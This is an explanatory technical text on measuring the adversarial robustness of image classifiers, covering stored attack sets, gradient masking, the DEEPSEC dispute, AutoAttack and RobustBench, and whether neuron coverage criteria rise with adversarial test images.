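Accuracy under the four attacks averages 54.1%, more than four points above the worst-case score. The most damaging of the four leaves accuracy at 51.07%, still above the worst-case score, so the others must have caused errors on some images that it missed. AutoAttack, a package of four stronger attacks, lowers accuracy by another 1.6 points.

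### Why a stored set goes stale

Reusing one saved adversarial set takes less time than running fresh attacks on every model, but it can give the wrong accuracy under attack for models it wasn't made against. The four-pixel model from the discussion of the standard attacks shows why. Its weights are 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, and a sign step of 0.2 against those weights turns the grey seed into an image with pixels of 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7. The score falls from 0.6 to −0.2, and the label flips.

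A second model has weights 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 and a bias of −0.9. It also gives the seed a score of 0.6, and a fresh sign attack flips its label at the same ε, 0.15. But it gives the stored image a score of 0.2, so the label doesn't change. The stored image has a higher second pixel than the seed, which lowers the first model's score but raises the second's. On this one-image file, the first model therefore has an accuracy of 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally easy to fool.

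Real networks have more in common than these two models, so some stored images do fool a network they weren't made for, though far fewer than a new attack on that network would produce, as in Dong and colleagues' tests on Inception v4. Retraining also moves the boundaries between classes, so stored images can stop working when developers update the model used to make them.

Carlini (2019), in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, compares this kind of test to inventing a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it only because nobody had written malware for that order, so the computer would be no more secure.

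A stored set can still measure resistance to an attacker who has no access to the model and can only reuse images made for another one. It can also supplement fresh attacks. Any stored image that fools the new model within the perturbation limit is a real error, so counting it can only make the worst-case score more accurate.

### When attacks fail for the wrong reason

A fresh attack can also miss errors, sometimes because it is too weak. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* advises against relying on FGSM alone, because many defences stop it almost completely. For example, a network trained on FGSM images can learn to give misleading gradients at the seed, so a single large step goes the wrong way while smaller steps still find an error.

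Another reason is that the gradient contains no useful information. Suppose a developer makes the four-pixel model round each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the score, so every slope is zero. FGSM, BIM and PGD without a random start all return the seed unchanged, and the model appears perfectly robust. But rounding does not change the image with pixels of 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7, which still gets a score of −0.2.

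The tester can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the label but ignoring it when computing the slopes, a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. If a defence is random, for example because the model adds noise to each image before classifying it, the slopes change from one run to the next. The tester then averages them over many runs, which is called Expectation over Transformations. Both are adaptive attacks, meaning that the tester designs them around a particular defence.

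Sometimes the fault is a programming error. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Changing one line of the evaluation code reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Carlini also found evidence in the defence paper's figures that something was wrong.

Several checks can reveal such faults:

| Check | What a working attack should do | Warning sign |
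|---|---|---|
| Add steps | Accuracy falls, then levels off | Accuracy is still falling at the last step |
| Add random starts | Accuracy falls slightly, then levels off | Each new start breaks many more images |
| Raise ε | Accuracy falls to chance or below by ε = 0.5 | Accuracy rises or stops falling early |
| Compare with FGSM | An attack with many steps breaks at least as many images | FGSM breaks more |
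| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It finds few errors that gradient attacks missed | It finds many more |
| Try images made for a similar model | They succeed less often than fresh attacks | They succeed more often |

The check on ε works because every change allowed at a small limit is also allowed at a larger one, so raising ε should never make the attacker do worse. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same grey.

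Passing all of these checks does not show that an attack is strong enough, because a new defence may make it fail in a way that none of them detects.

### The dispute over DEEPSEC

Most of these problems came up in an argument over DEEPSEC, the benchmark Carlini also criticized for its large ε values. In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) compared 16 attacks and 13 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary network, attacked randomly selected clean images and saved the results. They then built defended versions of the network and tested them on the saved images.

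They concluded that most defences could stop some attacks but none could stop them all, and that defences which retrain the model usually did better than the rest. They also found that methods for detecting adversarial images performed about equally well.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, argued that the study didn't support these conclusions because it had never attacked the defended models directly. It had only measured how well images made to attack an undefended network transferred to the defended models. Carlini wrote that most of the defences offered 0% robustness against the best known attacks.

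The choice of saved images also distorted the comparison between attacks. For each attack, Ling and colleagues used only the images that had fooled the original network. One attack, LLC, takes a single step towards the class that the model considers least likely, while ILLC takes many small steps towards it. Against a model trained on PGD images, LLC succeeded with 39% of 134 images and ILLC with 16.3% of 1,000. ILLC therefore caused about three times as many errors as LLC (163 against 52), despite its lower success rate.

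Carlini also found that the attacks were less effective than they should have been on MNIST:

| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate for comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own code, same model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | CleverHans code |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier work |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier work |

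The FGSM result is the clearest evidence of a faulty attack because Carlini used the same model. The last two comparisons are less direct, since a different model could explain part of the gap. Attacks on MNIST also succeeded less often with a limit of 0.6 than with a limit of 0.2, which pointed to a fault even without an outside comparison.

The results also varied widely between runs. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so two single runs of equally strong attacks could easily differ by 15 points. DEEPSEC gave no error bars, so readers could not tell which differences were real.

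The sharpest disagreement was over DEEPSEC's practice of averaging each defence's results over attacks that used different norms and perturbation budgets. Carlini worked out that a score of 60% would describe an attacker who chooses a norm at random (L∞ with 50% probability, L2 with 45% and L0 with 5%), then chooses one of the attacks for that norm at random, and fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. DEEPSEC also tested some models against kinds of change that their designers had never claimed the models could resist.

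DEEPSEC's maintainer defended the averages when replying to Carlini (2019) in *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis*. The maintainer wrote that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither is secure against every attack, and that an average could likewise show which defence was "statistically more secure". The maintainer added that Mądry and colleagues' model was robust only within a strict limit, so its accuracy there was not a true worst case either.

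Carlini agreed that security comes in degrees but said that accuracy under the strongest attack already measures the degree. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.031, Mądry and colleagues' model kept about 45% accuracy, while PixelDefend, another defence, kept 9%. An average over weaker attacks can hide that difference. The maintainer's analogy would work better if DEEPSEC's average reflected how often real attackers use each method, but it reflected only which attacks the researchers had included.

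The maintainer responded to the complaint about saved images by saying that the paper had stated near the beginning that its attackers would not know about any defences, and that nobody can prove an adaptive attack is the best possible one. Both points are true, but neither justifies skipping a direct attack on the defended model, because such an attack needs no special adaptation. Carlini accepted that a study of transfer was useful, and asked the researchers to say in every general conclusion that they had measured transfer. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences worked against white-box attacks.

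In a reply to *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019), the maintainer admitted that the code had mistakenly trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, whereas the original method uses only adversarial ones, and promised to fix it. But the maintainer defended using the same small network and short training for every defence, arguing that anything else would be unfair. Mądry joined the discussion and largely sided with Carlini, writing that equal conditions can be a fair basis for comparison, but not if they cripple one of the methods.

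Developers last changed DEEPSEC's code on 21 May 2019, and 15 issues were still open in August 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* entry. DEEPSEC's results remain useful as measurements of transfer, but not as a ranking of defences.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is now the usual starting point for measuring robust accuracy. It is a package of four attacks that run in a fixed order and need no tuning, as Croce and colleagues explain:

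1. APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that begins with large steps and shortens them when the loss stops rising.
2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio follows the same procedure but maximizes a different loss.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that pushes the image into a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps each change that makes the model's output worse.

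The loss in the second attack is

−(logit of the true class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

With logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the first class correct, the loss is −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53. If a defence multiplies every logit by 80, the loss stays the same because the factor cancels out. The second attack can therefore still work when very large logits, like those produced by defensive distillation, cause the first to fail.

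Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, which saves time and gives the worst-case score. Croce and colleagues include a short demonstration with their code that runs only the first two attacks, using 50 CIFAR-10 images, a model from 2019 and a limit of 8/255.

| Stage | Images labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| After APGD with cross-entropy | 27 of 50 | 54% |
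| After APGD with the logit ratio | 26 of 50 | 52% |

The first attack broke 19 of the 46 images, and the second broke one of the remaining 27, which left 26 of the 50 images correctly classified, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack from the Foolbox library had left 29 of the 50 correctly classified, or 58%. The model's robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack on the whole test set is 59.53%. This is higher than 52% only because 50 images are a small sample, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

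AutoAttack partly protects against misleading gradients, because one of its four attacks, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. If Square Attack fools the model on many images where the first three attacks failed, the gradients are probably uninformative, and AutoAttack can flag the result as potentially unreliable. But because the four attacks are public and fixed, developers may build defences that happen to stop them without being robust to others.

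### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings, and its organizers run the attacks themselves instead of accepting figures from a model's developers. To make these standard attacks reliable, Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the image is not zero in general, which rules out defences that rely on rounding.
- The model has no random component, so the same image always produces the same output.
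- The model does not solve an optimization problem for each image before labelling it, because computing slopes through that process is very difficult or slow.

These rules exclude some defences that might work, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable results for fewer models to a wider comparison that might greatly overstate robustness. They plan to relax the rules if someone develops a dependable standard test for the excluded models.

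*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a defence that is hard to test. It adds a final stage to a network that has already had robust training. This stage compares an image's internal features with a typical set of features for each class, and builds those typical sets partly from the original network's predictions for the current batch of images. A tiny change to an image can alter one of those predictions and abruptly shift the comparison, but the gradient does not reflect this shift.

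Wang used AutoAttack on several substitute models, including the network's original final stage, to find images that would fool the defended model. This is a more demanding test than running AutoAttack on the defended model alone, but it is weaker evidence than an independent attack because Wang designed both the defence and the test.

RobustBench also accepts outside attacks on the models it lists. If one lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in Croce and colleagues' paper, these extra attacks made almost no difference. The leading model's accuracy fell from 66.58% to 66.56%, or two images out of 10,000.

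### The best results on CIFAR-10

In Bunzel's July 2026 compilation, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a 2024 model, has the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 75.28%. But in a copy saved in February 2026 of the table that Croce and colleagues keep with RobustBench's code, the same model ranks second, with a robust accuracy of 73.10%. The WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also from 2024, ranks first in that table, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

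The two sources probably use different columns of the leaderboard. For the three older models mentioned above, the table kept with the code gives the best known accuracy, not the AutoAttack score. If it does the same for MeanSparse, an outside attack broke about 218 images that AutoAttack had missed. MeanSparse modifies a network after training by removing small variations in its internal features, which could shrink the gradients that gradient attacks follow. By worst-case scoring, then, the best current figure is 73.71%.

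The table with the code also shows how the record has changed. Each row below gives the most robust model from one year's papers.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | WideResNet-A4 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
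| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 14 points in five years, and clean accuracy rose by four points. Bunzel's compilation of 98 models includes none from after 2024, so a newer model may do better.

Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. The best ordinary classifier that Bunzel found for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, about 12 points above the average for the 98 robust models. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.59 points. For exact matches alone, it was 7.92 points.

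### MNIST and SVHN

RobustBench has four rankings for adversarial attacks: two for CIFAR-10, under different norms, and one each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It has none for MNIST or SVHN, and researchers maintain no comparable ranking for either, so neither has an agreed best result.

RobustML, an older website, lists published defences and outside attempts to break them. One of its MNIST entries is defensive distillation, whose designers claimed that an attacker allowed to change 112 pixels would succeed only 0.45% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's attack later defeated it. The site records claims but runs no standard attack of its own, and Croce and colleagues note that outside researchers submit new tests too rarely to keep it comprehensive.

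Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3. This is a familiar reference point, but it dates from 2017 and comes from PGD alone, so it should not be treated as the current record. SVHN has no standard ε. A tester can run AutoAttack on either dataset, but should also run it on any earlier model used for comparison, with the same norm and ε.

For some models, a mathematical proof can supplement the attacks. The proof gives a lower bound on the share of images that are safe from every change within the limit, and the attacks give an upper bound. If a proof covers 80% of the images and the strongest attack leaves 88% correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 80% and 88%. Croce and colleagues leave such proofs out of their rankings because the proofs often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models that were not trained with them in mind.

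### More than one kind of change

A high rank on RobustBench applies to one norm and one limit. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) built a leaderboard, *MultiRobustBench*, for a wider range of attacks. They tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides changes limited by a norm, the attacks included bending the image, shifting its colours and adding distortions like those from JPEG compression.

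Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, so plain accuracy can make a model look worse than its rivals just because the attack is difficult. Dai and colleagues therefore compare a model's accuracy with the best accuracy that any model achieves against the same attack:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × model's accuracy / best accuracy for that attack

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 45% under an L∞ attack, where the best model has 60%, and 20% under a colour attack, where the best model has 80%. Dividing each accuracy by the best one gives ratios of 75% and 25%, with an average of 50% and a minimum of 25%. The minimum shows the model's weakness to colour changes more clearly than the average does. But a high ratio doesn't mean that a model is safe. If the best model has an accuracy of only 10% against some attack, another model with 10% would have a ratio of 100%.

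Their second measure, the stability constant, shows how sharply accuracy changes when an attack differs slightly from the one used in training. It is the largest change in accuracy divided by the change in attack strength. Suppose a model trained against L2 changes of 0.50 is 60% accurate at that limit. If its accuracy is 59% at 0.51, the constant is 0.01/0.01, or 1. If its accuracy at 0.51 is 40%, the constant is 20, which suggests that the model learned to resist little beyond the limit used in training.

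Dai and colleagues found that defences had improved on average, but that every model did worse than random guessing against its most damaging attack. They define the worst case as the single attack that lowers accuracy the most. This is more lenient than counting an image as failed if any attack breaks it, which would give 10% accuracy in the ten-image example instead of 40%. But the result depends heavily on the strongest settings they included, so a tester who adopts this approach should check that people can still recognize the images at those settings.

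## Measuring coverage with an augmented test set

A coverage criterion measures how much of a network's internal behaviour a test set exercises. Unlike robust accuracy, it does not depend on whether the model's labels are right. In ordinary software testing, statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that the tests run. An instruction that no test has run may contain a bug, so some safety standards require full coverage.

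A neural network runs much the same instructions for every image, so statement coverage is of little use, and researchers look at its neurons instead. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total to produce its output for that image. Much of the evidence for coverage criteria comes from augmented test sets, where researchers add adversarial images to S0 and check whether the coverage score rises.

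### Criteria that count neuron outputs

Neuron coverage, which DeepXplore introduced, uses one threshold, t, for the whole network. For each image, the program rescales the outputs in each layer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If N is the number of neurons,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose rescaled output exceeds t for at least one image) / N

In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues objected that one neuron may always give small outputs and another always large ones, so no single threshold suits both. They ran the training images through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output. These two values mark the neuron's normal range, and any output outside it is a corner case. Three of their criteria use this range, the first after dividing it into k equal sections:

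k-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one image reaches) / (k × N)

boundary coverage = (neurons that go above their range + neurons that go below it) / (2 × N)

strong-activation coverage = (neurons that go above their range) / N

Their other two criteria rank the neurons within each layer:

top-k coverage = (neurons among the k most active in their layer for at least one image) / N

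top-k patterns = number of different combinations of top-k neurons across all layers

Suppose a network has one layer of four neurons, each with a normal range of 0 to 4. An unaltered image gives outputs of 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.2, and its altered copy gives 2.5, 4.6, 1.7 and 0.3.

| Criterion | Unaltered image | Both images |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | 4/16 = 25% | 5/16 = 31% |
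| Boundary coverage | 0/8 = 0% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Strong-activation coverage | 0/4 = 0% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Top-1 coverage | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Top-1 patterns | 1 | 2 |

Every score rises, but none of the calculations uses the image's label. A second unaltered image with the same outputs as the altered copy would raise the scores just as much.

Doubling boundary coverage and subtracting strong-activation coverage gives the share of neurons that go below their training range. This share is often small because many networks use ReLU, a function that turns every negative total into 0. A ReLU neuron that gave 0 for some training image can never go lower, so no test set can cover more than half of its corner cases.

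### Surprise, importance and transfer knowledge

Surprise coverage, from Kim and colleagues, starts with a surprise score for each image. The tester divides the scores from 0 to an upper limit, U, into n equal segments:

surprise coverage = (segments that contain at least one image's score) / n

The likelihood-based version measures how rare a response is, and the distance-based version measures how far it is from the training responses. If the upper limit U is 2 and the range up to U is split into four equal segments, scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 fill two segments, so coverage is 50%. A score of 2.5 would not increase coverage because it exceeds U. Kim and colleagues set this limit because an extremely surprising image may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign in a test of an animal classifier.

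Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, the paper that introduced DeepImportance, argue that testers should concentrate on the neurons that most influence the network's decisions. Their method has four steps:

1. Start from the network's output and work backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another, they get 4 and 2.
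2. Add up the relevance over many images and keep the m neurons in one layer with the highest totals.
3. Sort each of these neurons' training outputs into clusters of similar values.
4. List every possible combination of one cluster from each neuron.

Each test image then belongs to the combination whose cluster centres are nearest to its outputs, and

importance-driven coverage = (combinations to which at least one image belongs) / (all combinations)

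In the experiments, six neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations. Using all 84 neurons in one layer of LeNet-5 would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵, even with only two clusters per neuron, so m has to be small.

Transfer knowledge coverage, the criterion in DeepKnowledge, uses the same formula but selects the neurons differently. Missaoui and colleagues run the network on its own kind of data and on a second dataset, such as pictures of clothing for an MNIST model. For each neuron, they work out which images activate it most strongly in each dataset and turn the results into two probability distributions, p and q. They then compare these using the Hellinger distance:

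distance = √(Σ(√pⱼ − √qⱼ)²) / √2

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In their main tests, Missaoui and colleagues choose neurons with a distance between 0.01 and 0.05 that also respond to a wider variety of images in the second dataset. They think these neurons carry what the network has learned over to new data.

### Adding adversarial images to S0

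By this reasoning, adding adversarial images to S0 should increase coverage under a good criterion. These images cause errors, so an increase would mean that the coverage score reflects behaviour associated with errors. A test set with higher coverage should then be better at finding errors.

Ma and colleagues tried this on three MNIST networks. For LeNet-4, with as many altered images as originals, the results were:

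| Criterion | S0 | S0 + FGSM | S0 + BIM | S0 + JSMA | S0 + Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| Boundary | 9.1% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong-activation | 13.5% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Top-1 coverage | 62.2% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Top-3 patterns | 9,301 | 18,515 | 18,491 | 18,356 | 18,194 |

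LeNet-4 has 148 neurons and therefore 296 corner cases, one above and one below each neuron's range. S0 covered 27 of them, and adding the JSMA images raised the total to 48, with all 21 new cases above the range. Neuron coverage, by contrast, was almost the same for every set at all four thresholds that Ma and colleagues tried.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added 5,000 images from five attacks to the 10,000 in S0:

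| Criterion | MNIST, S0 | MNIST, all 15,000 | CIFAR-10, S0 | CIFAR-10, all 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based surprise | 29.5% | 62.0% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| Distance-based surprise | 46.0% | 72.3% | 66.2% | 84.1% |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 68.4% | 77.4% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Boundary | 6.5% | 43.5% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Strong-activation | 10.9% | 57.3% | 12.6% | 47.7% |
| Neuron coverage | 42.7% | 45.5% | 26.2% | 27.0% |

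Scores on the two newer criteria also rose. With six important neurons in LeNet-4, Gerasimou and colleagues' score rose from 58.8% on S0 to between 62.8% and 66.5%, depending on the attack. Missaoui and colleagues' score for their own LeNet-4, using 20% of the candidate neurons, rose from 37.39% to 51.11% with BIM images. Their score for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 38.76% to about 45% with each of four attacks. The effect was much weaker on SVHN, where the score for LeNet-5 went from 17.88% to at most 19.21%.

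### Errors or unusual outputs?

Results from two of the attacks in Kim and colleagues' study suggest that the scores respond more to unusual outputs than to errors. BIM-A stops altering an image once the model misclassifies it, while BIM-B continues. On CIFAR-10, adding 1,000 BIM-A images raised strong-activation coverage from 13.71% to 13.80%. Adding 1,000 BIM-B images then raised it to 47.11%. Yet the two attacks cause about the same number of errors, as Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had the same accuracy under both.

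BIM-B images came later in the sequence, but BIM-A had added so little that the order cannot explain the difference. A tester who chose images by strong-activation coverage would therefore skip most of the BIM-A images, even though they cause errors with smaller changes. Distance-based surprise coverage on MNIST is an exception, rising by 8.9 percentage points with BIM-A and 2.2 with BIM-B.

The rise also varies greatly between studies that use the same criterion and network design. With FGSM images, boundary coverage for LeNet-4 rose from 9.1% to 12.2% in Ma and colleagues' study but from 7.9% to 38.8% in Gerasimou and colleagues'. JSMA raised coverage more than FGSM did in Ma and colleagues' study, but less in Gerasimou and colleagues'. The two networks had different weights, and the attacks may have used different values of ε. A ranking of attacks by how much they raise coverage on one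 network may not hold on another.

### More images, more coverage

Some of the rise comes from having more images. Suppose a neuron's range is divided into 10,000 sections and its outputs are spread evenly over them. The chance that 10,000 images all miss a given section is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, so the expected coverage is 63%. With 20,000 images it is 86%. Doubling the set therefore adds 23 percentage points even if the new images are ordinary.

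Real outputs cluster together, so the actual figures are lower, but the results in DeepGauge fit this pattern. On LeNet-4, k-multisection coverage rose by 10 to 13 points with 10,000 sections per neuron, but by only 3 to 7 points with 1,000, where S0 had already filled a larger share of the sections.

The effect of test set size is clearest for top-3 patterns. S0 gave 9,301 patterns from 10,000 images, and S0 with FGSM gave 18,515 from 20,000, so the number of patterns per image barely changed. On ImageNet, 5,000 original images gave 4,999 patterns, so the criterion measured little more than the number of images.

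Chen and colleagues measured 58.53% k-multisection coverage for a ResNet-20 on half the CIFAR-10 test set. Adding 5,000 Carlini-Wagner images raised it to 63.83%, but adding the other 5,000 original images instead raised it to 64.50%.

Missaoui and colleagues also recorded how coverage grew as they used more of S0, without any attack. For LeNet-4 on MNIST, the scores were:

| Criterion | Quarter of S0 | Half | Three quarters | All of S0 |
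|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 48.9% | 56.26% | 60.26% | 62.71% |
| Boundary | 4.76% | 11.90% | 14.28% | 15.47% |
| Strong-activation | 9.52% | 14.28% | 16.66% | 19.04% |
| Transfer knowledge, 20% of neurons | 25.75% | 31.23% | 35.33% | 37.39% |
| Neuron coverage | 23.80% | 23.80% | 23.80% | 23.80% |

They took the increase in their own score as evidence that it detects diversity. But a larger random sample is also more diverse, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from the effect of size.

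The reported figures allow a rough comparison between altered and unaltered images. The last quarter of S0 contains 2,500 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 6,500 for SVHN. If the adversarial sets were 30% of the size of S0, as stated for the main experiment, they were only slightly larger than that quarter. The table below shows how many percentage points each batch added to transfer knowledge coverage.

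| Network | Last quarter of S0 | BIM images |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 2.06 | 13.72 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 8.13 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1.89 | 6.23 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 1.94 | 0.55 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the BIM images added far more coverage than the unaltered ones, so the size of the test set alone does not explain the rise. On SVHN, they added less than the unaltered ones. The comparison is approximate because the size of the adversarial sets is uncertain and each new batch of unaltered images tends to add less coverage than the one before.

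### Harmless noise as a control

Gerasimou and colleagues added a set of noisy images to S0 as well as the adversarial sets. Their networks still labelled 97.4% of the noisy images correctly on average. The results for LeNet-4 were:

| Criterion | S0 | S0 + noise | S0 + Carlini-Wagner | S0 + JSMA | S0 + FGSM | S0 + BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-driven, m = 6 | 58.8% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 64.7% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
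| k-multisection | 69.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |
| Boundary | 7.9% | 10.8% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 38.8% | 41.0% |
| Strong-activation | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 20.8% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Top-3 coverage | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| Neuron coverage | 63.7% | 64.4% | 63.7% | 63.7% | 64.4% | 79.3% |

Adding noisy images raised k-multisection and boundary coverage more than adding Carlini-Wagner images did, even though nearly all the noisy images were classified correctly. An increase in either score therefore does not indicate that the new images cause errors.

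Every attack raised importance-driven coverage more than noise did, as Gerasimou and colleagues had hoped, but the difference was sometimes small. Noise added 3.2 points and Carlini-Wagner images added 4.0, so harmless changes could account for most of the Carlini-Wagner increase. They could account for about two fifths of the 7.7 points added by BIM.

Strong-activation coverage looks best in this comparison because it rose by more than 50 points with FGSM and BIM but did not change with noise. The noise may have been much weaker than those attacks, though. In another experiment in the paper, Gerasimou and colleagues added noise to only 15 of the 784 pixels in each MNIST image. With a standard deviation of 0.3, such noise has an L2 norm of about 1.2, compared with up to 8.4 for a full FGSM step at ε = 0.3. If they made the control images the same way, noise as large as the attack might have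 raised strong-activation coverage too.

The other experiment compared noise in random pixels with noise in the pixels most relevant to the network's decision. Importance-driven coverage for LeNet-4 was 64.2% with noise in random pixels and 65.8% with noise in relevant ones. Gerasimou and colleagues predicted a difference in this direction, but the 1.6-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of each figure, which was 2.7 points across five runs.

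### Scores that should not fall

If a tester keeps S0 and all the settings fixed, adding images cannot lower any of these scores. Missaoui and colleagues make this point about their own criterion, yet several entries in their results fall after they add adversarial images:

| Network | Criterion | S0 | S0 with adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage | 71.78% | 67.21% (BIM) |
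| LeNet-5, SVHN | Strong-activation | 39.28% | 13.80% (MIM) |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Likelihood-based surprise | 0.3% | 0.2% (MIM and BIM) |

Another two results contradict each other. For LeNet-5 on SVHN with FGSM images, strong-activation coverage is 83.20% and boundary coverage is 31.13%. Boundary coverage must be at least half of strong-activation coverage, or 41.6% here, even if no neuron goes below its range. The paper gives the same bounds for both criteria, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different set.

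Gerasimou and colleagues report similar drops. For example, likelihood-based surprise coverage for LeNet-4 falls from 14.4% to 10.9% after they add noise. Their paper gives a fixed upper limit for the surprise scores, which should have made a drop impossible. The score could have fallen if the program instead set the limit from the images in each set, because the segments would then have moved.

The larger increases in both papers hold despite these errors, but differences of a few points are hard to trust. A tester can avoid them by saving the list of sections, segments or combinations that S0 reaches and adding to it, instead of measuring each augmented set from scratch.

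### Test sets of equal size

To remove the effect of size, Chen and colleagues used their mixed sets, which each contain 1,000 images. For each combination of model and attack, they ranked the 500 sets by coverage and by share of adversarial images. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they are the same, −1 if they are reversed, and close to 0 if neither tends to rise or fall with the other. If a criterion rises because of the attack, its correlation should be clearly positive.

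| Criterion | LeNet-5 (MNIST), FGSM | LeNet-5 (MNIST), Carlini-Wagner | VGG-16 (CIFAR-10), FGSM | VGG-16 (CIFAR-10), Carlini-Wagner | ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10), FGSM | ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10), Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.03 | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Top-3 coverage | 0.53 | 0.18 | −0.43 | −0.17 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| k-multisection | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.33 | −0.49 |
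| Boundary | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Strong-activation | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.34 |

The full study covered nine models, including some for driving and speech, and 29 combinations of model and attack. Chen and colleagues call a correlation of 0.4 or more at least moderate. K-multisection coverage had a positive correlation of that size in one combination and a negative correlation in 13. Strong-activation coverage reached the 0.4 threshold in five combinations, the most of any criterion that counts neurons. The results were almost the same when they used the share of images that the model got wrong instead of the share that came from an attack.

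A smaller experiment measured Sign-Sign Coverage, which checks whether changing the sign of one neuron's output changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. This is too slow to compute for large networks, so the experiment used only VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with Carlini-Wagner images. Over 200 sets of 1,000 images, coverage tended to fall as the share of adversarial images rose, with a correlation of −0.54.

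Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to adversarial images covering much the same regions of a network's behaviour as ordinary ones. Replacing ordinary images with adversarial ones may therefore lose coverage of as many sections as it gains.

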